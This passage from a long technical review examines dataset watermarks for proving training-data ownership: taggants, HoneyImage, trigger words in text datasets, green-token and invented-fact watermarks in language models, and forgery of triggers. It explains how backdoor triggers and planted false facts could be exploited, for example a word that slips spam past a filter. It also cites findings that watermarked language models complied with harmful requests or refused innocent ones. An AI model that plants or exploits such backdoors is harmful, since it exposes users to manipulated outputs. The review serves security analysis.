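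The keys never appear in the dataset. For the "teapot" key, the owner picks some photographs of teapots, keeps their labels and changes their pixels by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels. The owner chooses these changes by gradient matching, so that a model trained on the photographs also learns to classify the noise as a teapot. The owner does this separately for each key, using a different group of photographs. To make the watermark sturdier, the owner averages the gradients over random crops, flips and colour changes, since the suspect's training will probably include some of these. A penalty for differences that a person would notice makes the changes harder to see.

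In the main experiments, the researchers altered 0.1% of the photographs, or about 130 per key. They made twenty keys and kept the ten that matched best.

### Bounding the chance of a false accusation

The owner sends the keys to the suspect model and counts a match whenever a key's label is among the model's k most probable classes. The researchers used k = 10, so the owner needs the model's top ten labels for each query but not their probabilities.

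An innocent model can match a key only by luck, because the owner drew the label without reference to the model. With C classes, the chance is k/C for each key. The number of matches among K keys follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in K tosses of a biased coin, and the p-value for n matches is

p = Σ (K choose z) · (k/C)ᶻ · (1 − k/C)ᴷ⁻ᶻ, summed over z from n to K.

Suppose a dataset has ten classes, the owner makes three keys, and the suspect service returns only its top label. A model that was not trained on the dataset matches each key with probability 1/10. It matches at least two of the three with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, and all three with probability 0.001. These probabilities hold even if the model labels every noise image "frog", because the owner chose each key's label at random, with a one-in-ten chance of "frog".

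This improves on the paired tests because the owner can calculate the risk beforehand and does not have to choose a margin τ.

With ten keys, 1,000 classes and k = 10, an innocent model has a 9.6% chance of matching at least one key, a 0.43% chance of matching at least two and a 0.011% chance of matching at least three. *Data Taggants* gives a false-positive rate of 0.4% for a rule that requires at least one match in ten, but that is the rate for at least two matches. An owner who acted on a single match would accuse almost one in ten innocent developers.

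Keeping only the best ten of twenty keys also affects the calculation. If a good match is easier to reach for classes that models already tend to assign to noise, the surviving labels are no longer random in the way the formula assumes. The error is limited, though, because a model can't match more of the ten surviving keys than of the original twenty. The chance of two or more lucky matches among twenty keys is 1.7%, which is a safe upper bound for the two-match rule.

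The bound also requires the owner to fix the keys before seeing the model's outputs. A dishonest owner could send noise to an innocent model, record its outputs and present the pairs as keys, so a court would want proof that the keys were chosen before the test.

Datasets with few classes need more keys. If a medical model returns only "disease" or "no disease", it will match half the keys on average even if it wasn't trained on the marked dataset. With ten keys, the owner would need all ten to match to get the p-value down to 0.001.

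### Detection and accuracy on ImageNet

The researchers trained vision transformers (DeiT), which process an image as a sequence of patches, and the more traditional ResNets. In the main experiment, the owner and the suspect both used a DeiT-small and the same training recipe. An average of 87.5% of the keys matched across four suspect models. Benign accuracy was 64.2%, the same as without the watermark.

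The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ pools all four models, but an owner normally has only one suspect model. The average and its spread imply that three models matched nine keys and one matched eight, so the individual p-values are about 10⁻¹⁷ for each of the three and 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the fourth. Nine matches would still be very strong evidence after accounting for the choice among twenty keys, since the p-value would be at most about 10⁻¹³.

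If the service returns only its top label, the evidence is much weaker. Each of the four models returned the planted label as its top answer for exactly one key. The p-value for one match is about 0.01, which is well below the usual 5% level but depends entirely on that single key.

The results also depend on how well the owner guesses the suspect model's training setup. The table shows selected results and lists benign accuracy with the watermark, then without it.

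| Owner's stand-in | Suspect model | Training recipe | Keys matched (top ten) | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | DeiT-small | Same | 87.5% | 64.2% / 64.2% |
| DeiT-small | DeiT-small | Different | 32.5% | 64.1% / 64.2% |
| DeiT-tiny | DeiT-medium | Different | 52.5% | 67.6% / 67.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | Different | 62.5% | 74.1% / 74.1% |
| ResNet-18 | DeiT-small | Different | 10.0% | 64.3% / 64.2% |
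| DeiT-tiny | ResNet-50 | Different | 12.5% | 77.8% / 77.9% |

The watermark hardly changes accuracy in any of the experiments, which is a better record than that of any backdoor design. But detection fails when the owner guesses the wrong family of network. The researchers trained 24 suspect models under this mismatch, and the reported averages and spreads imply that only one matched two keys. The rest matched one or none, as models not trained on the marked data often do. The paper nevertheless calls the watermark robust "even in this worst-case scenario". An owner could perhaps mark some images for each family, but the researchers did not test this.

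Other changes weakened the watermark less. When the suspect added 500 classes to the owner's 500, 62.5% of the keys still matched. When the suspect also discarded a fifth of the owner's images, 72.5% matched.

The same experiments tested two backdoor watermarks, BadNets and *Sleeper Agent*, at the same 0.1% rate, and the owner detected neither. Earlier researchers usually altered 10% of a dataset, so this shows that taggants need far fewer altered images, not that backdoors are weak in general. The comparison leaves out the domain watermark because its code had not been released.

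In *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2025) applied the design to audio. They made keys by turning random grids into audio, altered 1% of the recordings in two datasets, and found no measurable loss of accuracy. On the spoken-command dataset, the owner detected every suspect model for all but one type of key. The owner's and suspect's models always had the same architecture, so the experiments did not test the weakness found in the ImageNet results.

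### Whether a key is a backdoor

The researchers call their method "non-backdoor". In a footnote to an earlier draft, they explain that a trigger has to work on every legitimate image it is added to, whereas a key is one complete input. The audio paper similarly distinguishes targeted poisoning, which changes a model's answers on specific inputs, from backdoor poisoning, which changes them on any input that carries a pattern.

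Others use the word more broadly. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), an early paper on marking models, defines a backdoor as a set of inputs with planted labels that differ from the true ones. It allows for inputs without a true label, and read literally, any class planted on such an input is a wrong one. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats the true label of the trigger inputs as undefined and still calls them a backdoor. More recently, *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) describes synthetic inputs with random labels, which are keys in all but name, as "backdoor watermarking". (In that case the model's developer adds them to the training data directly.)

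Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to language models in *Winter Soldier*, using a random secret prompt in place of the noise image. Their subtitle uses the phrase "backdooring language models", a shift in the lead researcher's usage, although the paper contrasts its technique with backdoor poisoning. They also acknowledge that someone could use the technique to plant harmful behaviour.

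The name matters less than what the planted answer lets an attacker do, and that depends on how the attacker uses the key.

An attacker who submits the whole key, an unchanged noise image, gets the label planted with it, such as "teapot". This is useless in most applications, except against a system that should reject such an input. The argument that noise has no right answer fails there, because rejection is the right answer. Suppose the owner of a face dataset plants a key with an employee's label, and a company trains the model for its entrance gate on the data. An attacker who can feed image files to the gate might then enter as that employee by submitting the key, unless the system first checks that the picture contains a face.

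The risk is still smaller than with a targeted backdoor. The attacker can get only the classes that the owner happened to draw, and in the main experiment only one key in ten produced its label as the top answer. The second limit comes from the watermark's weakness, and the share rose to 57.5% when the owner and the suspect both used a simpler training recipe.

If a faint copy of the key's noise, laid over a photograph of a stop sign, also pushed the model towards the key's label, the key would be an ordinary trigger and the distinction in the footnote would no longer hold. *Data Taggants* doesn't test this, and nobody else appears to have published a test. The researchers did blend keys into photographs at 20% strength, but only in the training data, as a cruder way of planting keys to compare with gradient matching. They then queried the models with unblended keys.

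Another experiment replaced the noise with real test photographs that had random labels, so that a match would be a real misclassification. Only 27.5% of these keys matched within the top ten answers, none matched as the top answer, and after a full-length training run none matched at all. The method therefore seems poor at changing how a model classifies a real photograph. This is reassuring only indirectly, because the keys were photographs without noise over them, and models learned the noisy keys best.

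Someone with a watermarked model could easily run the missing experiment by blending each key into test images at several strengths and counting how many images change to the key's label. They would have to repeat this with fresh noise in place of the key, and with an unwatermarked model, because heavy noise disturbs any classifier. Until somebody does this, the evidence supports the claim that a whole key is mostly harmless, but not the stronger claim that data taggants plant no backdoor.

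### HoneyImage: making a few examples memorable

HoneyImage, from August 2025, is based on the honeytoken, a fake database record whose use exposes an intruder. A model keeps no log of the images it was trained on, so the owner looks for signs of memorisation, which requires no secret answer.

Models are usually surer of images they trained on, and membership inference uses this to guess whether an image was in the training data. For most images, the difference is too small to be reliable. HoneyImage enlarges it for a few of them:

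1. Split the dataset in half, train a stand-in model on each half, and score every image by the loss (−ln of the true class's probability) of the model that did not see it.
2. Select the images with the highest scores. In the experiments these were about 3% of the owner's dataset.
3. Train one stand-in model without these images and another with them.
4. Change the pixels slightly so that the first model's loss rises relative to the second's. Retrain the second model on the new versions and repeat, twenty times in all.

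The labels stay true. (The printed formula for step 4 has the wrong sign and would shrink the difference between the losses.)

To test a suspect model, the owner compares its loss on each altered image with that of a reference model not trained on the image. Suppose the reference model gives the true class a probability of 0.02, a loss of 3.91. A suspect trained on the image might give 0.90, a loss of 0.11, so the gap is 3.80. A suspect not trained on it that gives 0.03 has a gap of only 0.41. On skin-lesion images, the measured gaps were typically between 1 and 10, compared with 0.0001 to 0.1 for randomly chosen images. The owner needs the suspect's output probabilities, not just its predicted labels.

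### Six comparisons and a narrow measure of integrity

*HoneyImage* compares its method with three forms of membership inference and three backdoor watermarks on skin lesions (ISIC), abdominal scans (OrganMNIST), satellite images (EuroSAT) and CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for the two medical datasets. AUROC is the chance that an image gets a higher suspicion score from a model trained on the owner's data than from one that wasn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. "Harmlessness" is the paper's own measure.

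| Method | ISIC, AUROC | ISIC, harmlessness | OrganMNIST, AUROC | OrganMNIST, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-original (membership inference) | 0.641 | – | 0.593 | – |
| Model-loss (membership inference) | 0.679 | – | 0.559 | – |
| Model-lira (membership inference) | 0.658 | – | 0.613 | – |
| BadNets | 0.845 | 0.010 | 0.999 | 0.111 |
| Untargeted, poisoned-label | 0.758 | 0.022 | 0.815 | 0.004 |
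| Blended | 0.668 | 0.018 | 0.779 | 0.113 |
| HoneyImage | 0.887 | 0.988 | 0.913 | 0.949 |

HoneyImage clearly beat membership inference and came close to or beat the best backdoor watermark. It also held up better when the suspect's network differed from the owner's. Across four networks on ISIC, its average AUROC was 0.947, against 0.870 for BadNets and 0.641 for the untargeted watermark.

These scores are for single images. At the chosen threshold, 13% of checks on an ISIC model that had not used the owner's data wrongly indicated that it had, as did 17.5% on OrganMNIST. The owner can combine results from many images, but the method doesn't provide a p-value for the combined result. Multiplying the error rates would be wrong because one model's results on different images are not independent. A model much stronger than the owner's reference could do well on all the hard images and be wrongly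 flagged, which is the same problem as with the domain watermark. AUROC would not reveal this because each comparison in the experiments was between a model that had used the data and one of the same architecture that had not.

Data integrity in the paper covers stealthiness and harmlessness. Stealthiness measures how similar the altered images look to the originals. Harmlessness is the share of verification samples that a model trained on the marked data classifies correctly, which equals one minus the harmful degree that Guo and colleagues defined for the domain watermark. The harmlessness score of 0.988 on ISIC therefore corresponds to a harmful degree of 0.012.

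That number is weak evidence about harm. HoneyImage's verification samples are training images with true labels, and the method works by making models memorise them, so a high score is almost guaranteed. The same type of network was only 81.6% accurate on ISIC in general. The backdoors score near zero because their verification samples are the triggered images, which the backdoor makes the model misclassify.

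Neither measure is a test of security or the usual check of benign accuracy. The paper reports the accuracy of models trained on public and private data together, but not how the watermark changes accuracy on new images. That is worth knowing because the owner alters the hardest images. In a collection of skin lesions, these may include the unusual melanomas that a permitted user most needs the model to learn from. A model that memorises a faint artificial pattern may learn less from the lesion itself.

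### What the secret is worth to an attacker

For data taggants, the secret is the list of keys. An attacker who has it can make a watermarked model give a few fixed answers to noise, which matters only if the system accepts noise as a valid input. They can also use the keys to find out which models trained on the dataset, as the owner does. Nobody has published the blending experiment that would show whether they can disturb the model's answers on real pictures.

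HoneyImage's secret is which images the owner altered. A watermarked model classifies these images correctly, so an attacker who wants errors gains nothing directly by submitting them. They are more likely to fool models that never trained on them. An attacker who also had the original of an image could isolate the faint pattern and add it to other images, hoping the model had linked the pattern to the label. Each pattern occurs in only one training image, so the link is probably weak, but the paper includes no test of this attack.

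HoneyImage's clearer risk is to privacy, because it makes chosen images easier to recognise as training data. If the owner is a hospital, someone who obtained a patient's altered scan and could query the model could more easily confirm that the scan was in the hospital's collection.

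## Watermarks in text used to train language models

The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues lists text among the kinds of data that researchers have neglected in favour of images. Owners of text can mark their data with a trigger phrase, but most newer designs use a slight bias in word choice or an invented fact.

### A trigger that anyone can type

In *Did You Train on My Dataset?*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in three text datasets without false labels. Two of them, SST-2 and IMDB, contain film reviews, which a model classifies as positive or negative. The third, SNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

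The owner picks a target class, such as "positive", and takes 1% of its examples. They swap or insert a few words until an existing model misclassifies each text, but a person would still read it as positive. Then they add the trigger, so that a model trained on these texts has to rely on it, as in the label-consistent attack on images.

In one example, the owner changes "happy" to "cheery", inserts "female" before "actors" and adds the word "focusing" at the end. The trigger can also be a rare tense, such as "will have been having". In the table, the watermark success rate is the share of triggered texts that the model assigns to the target class.

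| Dataset | Benign accuracy without watermark | Trigger | Loss of accuracy (points) | Watermark success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.08% | Word | 0.23 | 90.32% |
| SST-2 | 92.08% | Tense | 0.37 | 84.95% |
| IMDB | 86.94% | Word | under 0.1 | 99.94% |
| IMDB | 86.94% | Tense | under 0.1 | 91.32% |
| SNLI | 86.99% | Word | 0.97 | 99.97% |
| SNLI | 86.99% | Tense | 1.17 | 90.23% |

Marking 1% of the target class means marking only about 0.5% of all the film reviews and 0.3% of SNLI. The method needed far more marked examples on images, where a coloured patch on 1% of the target class in CIFAR-10 succeeded 46.86% of the time. With 200 test texts and a margin of 0.1, the paired test detected every watermarked text model and flagged no unwatermarked one.

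Anyone who knows the word can add it to a negative review, and the SST-2 model will classify the review as positive about nine times in ten. A forum might train its spam filter on a dataset with this watermark, with "legitimate" as the target class. If the filter behaves like the IMDB model, a spammer can get almost every message through by ending it with "focusing". A typed word always matches the trigger exactly, unlike a strip of tape on a road sign. Spreading the errors across classes wouldn't help the forum, because its filter has only two classes and any misclassified spam would be labelled legitimate.

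Tang and colleagues require low distortion, effectiveness and stealth, but they set no requirement about attacks. They conclude that the triggers "can be safely employed" because models lose little accuracy, which is also what "harmless" meant in 2020.

Triggers also work in models that write text. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) tested backdoors that developers plant in their own models. The triggers worked about a third of the time in Llama 2 7B and more than 82% of the time in Llama 3 8B, and they remained detectable after further training.

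### A secret bias in word choice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates by their scores. A statistical watermark biases these choices. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026), the dataset's owner has a language model paraphrase the documents. At each step, the last two tokens and a secret key determine a random half of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens, and the paraphraser adds 4 to their scores.

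Adding 4 to the logit of every green token multiplies the odds of selecting a green token by e⁴, or about 55. If the green tokens together had a 50% chance of selection, they now have a 98% chance. If the sentence leaves almost no choice and the green tokens had a 0.1% chance, their chance rises to only about 5%. The half of the vocabulary that is green changes with each pair of preceding tokens, so no word becomes noticeably more common overall.

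A model trained on the paraphrases picks up a trace of the bias, an effect that *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) named radioactivity. To test for it, the owner feeds the marked documents to the suspect model and records its most likely next token at each position. Over 10,000 different positions, an unwatermarked model should pick a green token about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 is four standard deviations above that, which gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

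Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that this textbook calculation can be wrong because the key, the documents and the model's earlier training interact. They instead score a million random keys on the same predictions and rank the owner's key among them. If it ranks 50th, the p-value is 50 in a million.

### How much of the text must carry the mark

The researchers' main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and 1,500 documents about invented events. They divided the documents into groups, gave each group its own watermark key and trained models on 131 million tokens of mostly ordinary text. They varied the size of the groups and how often the documents appeared in training.

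The table compares four settings in which one key marked nearly the same share of the training tokens. An AUROC of 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The last column shows results for a loss-based membership test, which checks how well the model predicts the original, unmarked documents.

| Documents per key (about) | Average passes | Share of tokens | Watermark, AUROC | Watermark, p-value | Loss test, AUROC |
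|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 1.1 | 0.43% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 375 | 2.4 | 0.44% | 0.72 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 188 | 4.7 | 0.43% | 0.92 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 94 | 10.3 | 0.42% | 1.00 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 |

No single share is therefore enough. At roughly 0.4%, the owner has strong evidence if the model read a few documents ten times, but almost none if it read many documents once. The first row is based on only two watermarked and two unwatermarked models. Across all group sizes, the watermark separated the models almost perfectly at about nine or more passes.

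The loss test outperformed the watermark when the model had seen little marked text. In the hardest setting, where one key covered 0.05% of the tokens and the model read them about once, the loss test scored 0.98 and the watermark 0.57. The loss test does well because it pools many documents, and on single documents it scored only 0.60.

An owner may still prefer the watermark because the loss test requires the model's probabilities and a set of similar documents that the model has never seen. The loss test doesn't produce a p-value, so the owner needs those documents to set a threshold. The watermark test needs only the model's most likely next token, but it needs this at every position in the documents, which a commercial service may not offer at a reasonable price.

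The watermark was also hard to detect in longer training runs of about 10.5 billion tokens. Half a million marked tokens (0.005%) were undetectable when the model read them once. When it read them eight or sixteen times, so that they made up as much as 0.077% of the tokens, the test clearly identified models trained from scratch, but not those that started from the pretrained Qwen model. One of the two keys also gave high readings on models that had never seen marked text. An owner who drew such a key could accuse an innocent developer, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest checking keys on clean models first.

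Two other designs need only text that the suspect model writes. *Leave No TRACE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases the training text with SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind, and scores only the positions where the choice of word was most uncertain. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) picks 250 random pairs of common words, such as "primarily" and "occurs", and edits the examples so that the two words of a pair appear together more often. The owner then checks whether the pairs also appear together in 20,000 texts from the suspect model.

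In Huang and colleagues' comparison, their own test detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs, TRACE in 36, and the green-token test on generated text in 10. They detected the watermark in all four models they tried when marked text made up 3.3% of the training tokens, but only in the two larger models when it made up 0.7%.

### A switch or a shift in style

A trigger word changes the model's answer most of the time, but a statistical watermark has a far smaller effect on the model's output, even when the evidence for it is very strong. In the most heavily marked setting that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried, one key covered 6.3% of the tokens and the p-value was about 10⁻⁸⁷. The marked documents contained about 500,000 tokens. If the test counted at least a third of those positions, a rough calculation shows that the model picked green tokens only 51% to 53% of the time, compared with the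 50% expected without a watermark.

A weak push toward green words is of little use to someone with the key. They could look for a prompt after which the word they want is green, but half of the vocabulary would be green too, and the push would matter mainly where the model was already almost undecided. An average can hide stronger effects, though, and a model that has read a marked passage many times may have learned some of its word choices firmly.

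Paraphrasing may harm permitted users more, because it can change what a text means. Huang and colleagues used a language model to check whether questions from the MMLU benchmark still had the same answer after marking. It classified the answer as unchanged for 82% of questions with the green-token watermark and 96% with their own edits. They used GPT-5 for their own edits and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B for the other method, which explains some of the gap. For an owner of medical text, a paraphrase that alters a dose is a more serious concern than a slight bias toward certain words.

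### Invented facts and unstable passages

*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a watermark that a person can test by asking the model a question. The researchers generated documents about a dish that doesn't exist, the "Heritage Pie" of Argentina, made with pheasant, okra and papaya. In a small model trained on 100 million tokens, 256 such documents, less than 0.1% of the data, were enough for a significant result.

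They also continued training OLMo-7B, a larger model, on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie, and then trained it to answer trivia questions. When asked about the pie, the model gave the planted details 76.5% of the time. The owner can run this test using the model's answers, without access to its probabilities.

The watermark teaches the model a false claim that anyone can elicit, whether or not they know the secret. This hardly matters when the claim is about a pie, but the method's subjects also include medical instruments and laws, where a confident false answer could hurt somebody. A fraudster who learned an invented name could also sell a product under that name, and the model would already describe it as real.

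Cui and colleagues reply that website owners can hide the documents from ordinary visitors, so that only unauthorised scrapers collect them. Their reply doesn't account for authorised scrapers or for anyone who later queries the scraper's model. The researchers read 200 of the generated documents and found no harmful content, but they did not test whether an attacker could exploit what the model had learned.

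*SLIM* (Wu and Cao, 2026) makes a model trained on the marked text erratic just after a chosen opening, instead of teaching it a fact. The owner takes one passage, writes 16 or more versions of its opening with the same meaning, and gives each a different continuation. To test a model, the owner asks it to continue the opening 60 times and checks whether the first three words vary more than expected.

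This watermark is a very local malfunction. Anyone who types the opening of the marked passage may get an invented continuation, and paraphrasing the opening may have the same effect, because the method relies on the model treating paraphrases alike. Wu and Cao report in a section on harmlessness that scores on three general benchmarks changed by less than 0.02. Like benign accuracy, those scores don't measure how far the confusion spreads around the marked passage or what an attacker could do with it.

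### Assumed safety

Researchers have assumed that these newer text watermarks don't make the trained model more vulnerable. Nobody appears to have tested this assumption by giving an attacker the key, the invented fact or the marked opening. Zhang and colleagues require that marking preserve meaning and usefulness, leave the text's overall distribution unchanged and produce a signal specific to the owner's key. Huang and colleagues measure meaning and usefulness. A model could pass all of these checks and still refuse fewer dangerous requests when prompts follow the secret pattern.

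It is reasonable to assume that a faint bias in word choice is harmless, but results from a related problem show why the assumption needs testing. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) examined models that apply a green-token watermark as they write. Some complied with harmful requests, refused innocent ones or got facts wrong, and much of the change did not show up in measures of text quality. A model that has only been trained on watermarked text carries a much weaker bias, so its refusals may not change. However, the model that paraphrases the dataset to add the watermark applies the full bias, and any errors this causes go into the dataset.

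The closest measurement of harm comes from a system that looks up documents when it answers rather than training on them. *Towards Copyright Protection for Knowledge Bases of Retrieval-augmented Language Models via Reasoning* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the system two correct lines of reasoning for each of the owner's questions, and a secret phrase brings up the owner's version. The harmful degree, here the share of wrong answers to those questions, averaged 0.10 to 0.19 across three datasets, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for watermarks that plant wrong answers. This is good evidence that an owner can mark the reasoning and mostly keep the answer right, but it covers only the 100 questions per dataset that the owner chose. The owner can also remove this watermark by deleting the marked documents, which is impossible once a model has trained on marked text.

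## Who can find and use the trigger

How dangerous a watermark is depends on who can get its trigger. The dataset's owner always has it. Outsiders may find it in the public data or reconstruct it from a trained model, and a company accused of infringement sees it when the owner sends images containing it to the company's service.

Staff and thieves with access to the owner's files can get the secret too. The owner has to store it for as long as they might want to prove infringement, and can't recall models that others have trained in the meantime. The only protection against a dishonest owner is a watermark whose secret is little use in an attack.

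### Finding the mark in the public data

In their black-box verification paper, Li and colleagues wanted marked images to look natural to dataset users, so that infringers would not notice them. But software can find marks that people overlook. *Forging the Unforgeable* tested a detector that looks for unusual fine detail on six targeted watermarks, each applied to 10% of CIFAR-10. For five of them, it distinguished marked images from clean ones with more than 99% accuracy. The 90.2% accuracy for BadNets may mean very little, because a detector that flagged nothing would score 90% if a tenth of the test images were marked. The paper doesn't state what proportion were.

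When the same pattern appears in the data and in the owner's queries, anyone who finds the marked images has found the trigger. This also applies to the poisoned-label untargeted watermark. Li and colleagues tested it against two filters that look for training images with unusual internal features. Of the images that the first filter (spectral signatures) flagged, 10.96% were marked, about the same share as in a random selection. For the second (activation clustering), the share was 52.61%. Li and colleagues describe the watermark as resistant to some extent, and a user who deleted every flagged image would lose many good ones. But someone looking for the trigger could easily spot it among the images that the second filter flagged, because about half of them have the same square.

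The clean-label version hides its trigger better. The two shares were 9.40% and 20.51%, and the visible square never appears in the released images. The domain watermark and EntropyMark have the same advantage.

### Reconstructing the trigger from a model

Neural Cleanse, the backdoor detector that Guo and colleagues used on the domain watermark, needs a trained model and some ordinary images. If it finds an unusually small pattern that makes the model assign images to one class, the model probably has a backdoor, and the pattern should resemble the trigger.

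Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on three watermarked CIFAR-10 models. The pattern it found for BadNets looked like the real trigger, but the patterns for the two untargeted watermarks were meaningless. They explain that the tool relies on a target class, which an untargeted watermark doesn't have. They also argue that the clean-label version escapes such tools because its pattern differs from image to image. The pattern does vary across the training images, but Neural Cleanse examines the finished model, which reacts to one fixed square.

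The result shows that one tool designed for targeted backdoors fails on untargeted ones. An attacker might still reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that causes errors of any kind, which does not require a target class. Such a search worked well in the experiment on model watermarks described earlier, although that experiment did not include an untargeted dataset watermark.

The tool did not flag the domain watermark either, but it may be unable to detect that watermark. It is also a poor test for EntropyMark, whose trigger should leave the predicted class unchanged. Data taggants and HoneyImage use no pattern that the owner adds to ordinary pictures, so the tool has nothing to reconstruct unless their secrets also work as triggers.

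A hidden trigger stops some attackers, but it also prevents permitted users from checking their own models. If the driver-assistance company in the earlier example ran Neural Cleanse on a model with a simple patch watermark, it would probably get a warning. With an untargeted watermark, it would see a meaningless pattern and might conclude that the model was safe. Li and colleagues explicitly require that "dataset users can not identify the watermark", and they do not exempt permitted users.

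Screening inputs while the model is in use works no better. STRIP overlays a suspicious image with various others and measures how much the predictions vary. A targeted trigger keeps forcing the same answer, so the entropy of the averaged predictions is low. The entropy was 0.0093 for BadNets, a targeted attack, but 1.54 and 1.20 for the poisoned-label and clean-label untargeted watermarks. A permitted user who relied on STRIP would therefore probably let the stamped images through.

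### Forged patterns

An attacker doesn't need the owner's exact pattern if a different one has the same effect. *Forging the Unforgeable* shows this for the six targeted watermarks it tests. In its scenario, a company accused of infringement finds the marked images in the public dataset. The company then trains a small network to generate a different-looking pattern that affects its model in the same way, and presents this pattern as a rival watermark. Without a dated record, the owner can't prove which watermark came first.

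The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 100,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19 for each. The forged patterns made the models assign 86.9% to 100% of stamped images to the target class, compared with 81.0% to 100% for the originals. When the model returned probabilities, every forged pattern passed the ownership test with a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. For a faint line on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the forged pattern's p-value was about 10⁻¹²¹, compared with 10⁻⁵³ for the original. When the model returned only labels, the forged patterns were significant wherever the originals were, with one doubtful case whose p-value the paper reports as 0.015 in one table and 0.15 in another.

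The p-value was 1 in every test of the forged patterns on unwatermarked models, which suggests that they exploit the planted backdoor. If they had worked on those models too, they would be ordinary adversarial patterns and the watermark would not be to blame. However, where the paper gives the average change in the target class's probability for both the original and the forged pattern, the two-digit figures are nearly always the same. The same figures recur for forgeries made with two other versions of the training loss. Different patterns are unlikely to agree so closely, so some of these entries may not be separate measurements.

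The paper also presents a theorem that any scheme which tests only a model's behaviour is open to forgery. The proof assumes that the attacker has already found a pattern with the same effect as the watermark, and shows that the test can't distinguish the two. It doesn't establish that such patterns exist for untargeted or domain watermarks, and the experiments didn't include either type.

Forging a working pattern is different from recovering the owner's. The forger in this study starts from marked images, so they already have the owner's pattern, which an attacker could use directly. The forgeries do show that several patterns can activate the same backdoor, so protecting one pattern doesn't stop an attacker from using another. The paper reports results only for the model used to create the forged pattern, so it is unclear whether the pattern works on another company's model.

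The paper suggests that owners register a cryptographic hash of the trigger before releasing the data, to help settle disputes. The hash is a short fingerprint that proves the trigger existed by the registration date without revealing it. Registration would help the owner, but it would not make a permitted user's model any less vulnerable.

### When the owner proves ownership

In an ordinary ownership test, the owner sends the suspect model perhaps 100 images with the trigger. In *ZeroMark* (2024), Guo, Li and colleagues object that earlier designs assumed verification would happen only once and in private. They worry that an infringer who sees the trigger could remove the watermark or strip the trigger from later queries. The trigger in the infringer's logs also works on every other model trained on the dataset, which puts permitted users at risk too. In the traffic-sign example, a company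 that the university caught infringing would learn how to make a licensed competitor's system misread stop signs.

ZeroMark avoids sending the trigger by having the owner send images on the model's decision boundary, where two classes are tied. The owner uses only the predicted labels to estimate which change to such an image would raise a given class's score fastest. In a model with a targeted backdoor, the estimated change for the target class tends to resemble the trigger. The owner measures this resemblance privately by taking the cosine similarity between the two and subtracting the average similarity to random patterns in the same position.

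The resemblance is weak but detectable. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the highest similarities averaged 0.10 for the target class and 0.03 for the others. About 26% of the target-class scores exceeded every score for the other classes. If samples are independent, the chance that at least one of ten target-class scores does so is 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95%. Guo and colleagues used 500 images in the full test. Across four watermarks and two datasets, p-values were between 10⁻⁶⁷ and 10⁻¹² for infringing models and at least 0.74 for innocent ones. A test on CIFAR-10 took about half an hour.

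The ZeroMark paper also estimates how much the queries reveal by measuring the mutual information between them and the watermarked images. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it was 64.3 when the owner sent stamped images, 18.1 with ZeroMark and 15.9 for ordinary images. The paper acknowledges that it has no proof that a suspect can't recover the watermark from the queries. The resemblance is a property of the model, so someone with the model could look for traces of the trigger without seeing any query. They would not have the owner's pattern to compare with, and at a similarity of 0.10 the traces would be far from a copy of it.

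ZeroMark doesn't work for untargeted watermarks because they have no target class to examine, so an owner who chose one to reduce the risk to permitted users still has to reveal the trigger in every test. Disclosure matters less for data taggants, where the suspect gets a few noise images, and for HoneyImage, whose queries are already in the public dataset.

The method does work for the domain watermark. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues treated class 0 as the watermark's target class and started from images of other classes. The changes that raised the score of class 0 resembled the effect of the secret style, with an average top similarity of 0.099, compared with 0.028 for the remaining classes. A model with a hidden shortcut to class 0 would behave this way, but the similarity is small, so the result is only a hint of a targeted backdoor.

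### Telling permitted users

In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) argue that people who poison data for a good purpose should tell authorised users about it. They propose adding a second mark to the poisoned images and giving authorised users a key that detects it.

The key is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value. The detector multiplies each pixel value by the matching number in the key and adds up the results. For example, if an image has the values 0.5, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, and the key is (+1, −1, −1, +1), the sum is 0. When the owner raises the first and last values by 0.06 and lowers the other two by 0.06, the sum becomes 0.24.

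A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing 1,000 of them by 16 of 256 brightness levels raises the sum by about 63, while a random key of this kind typically gives an unmarked image a sum within about 55 of zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that a mark added after the poisoning must change on the order of √d/ε values, where d is the number of values in an image and ε is the largest change to any value. Leaving out constants, that is about 880 for CIFAR-10. If the poisoner reserves separate pixels for the mark, the number is on the order of 1/ε², or about 250.

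The table shows their results for Narcissus, a clean-label targeted backdoor attack, on CIFAR-10. AUROC measures how well the key separates marked from unmarked images, and backdoor success is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class.

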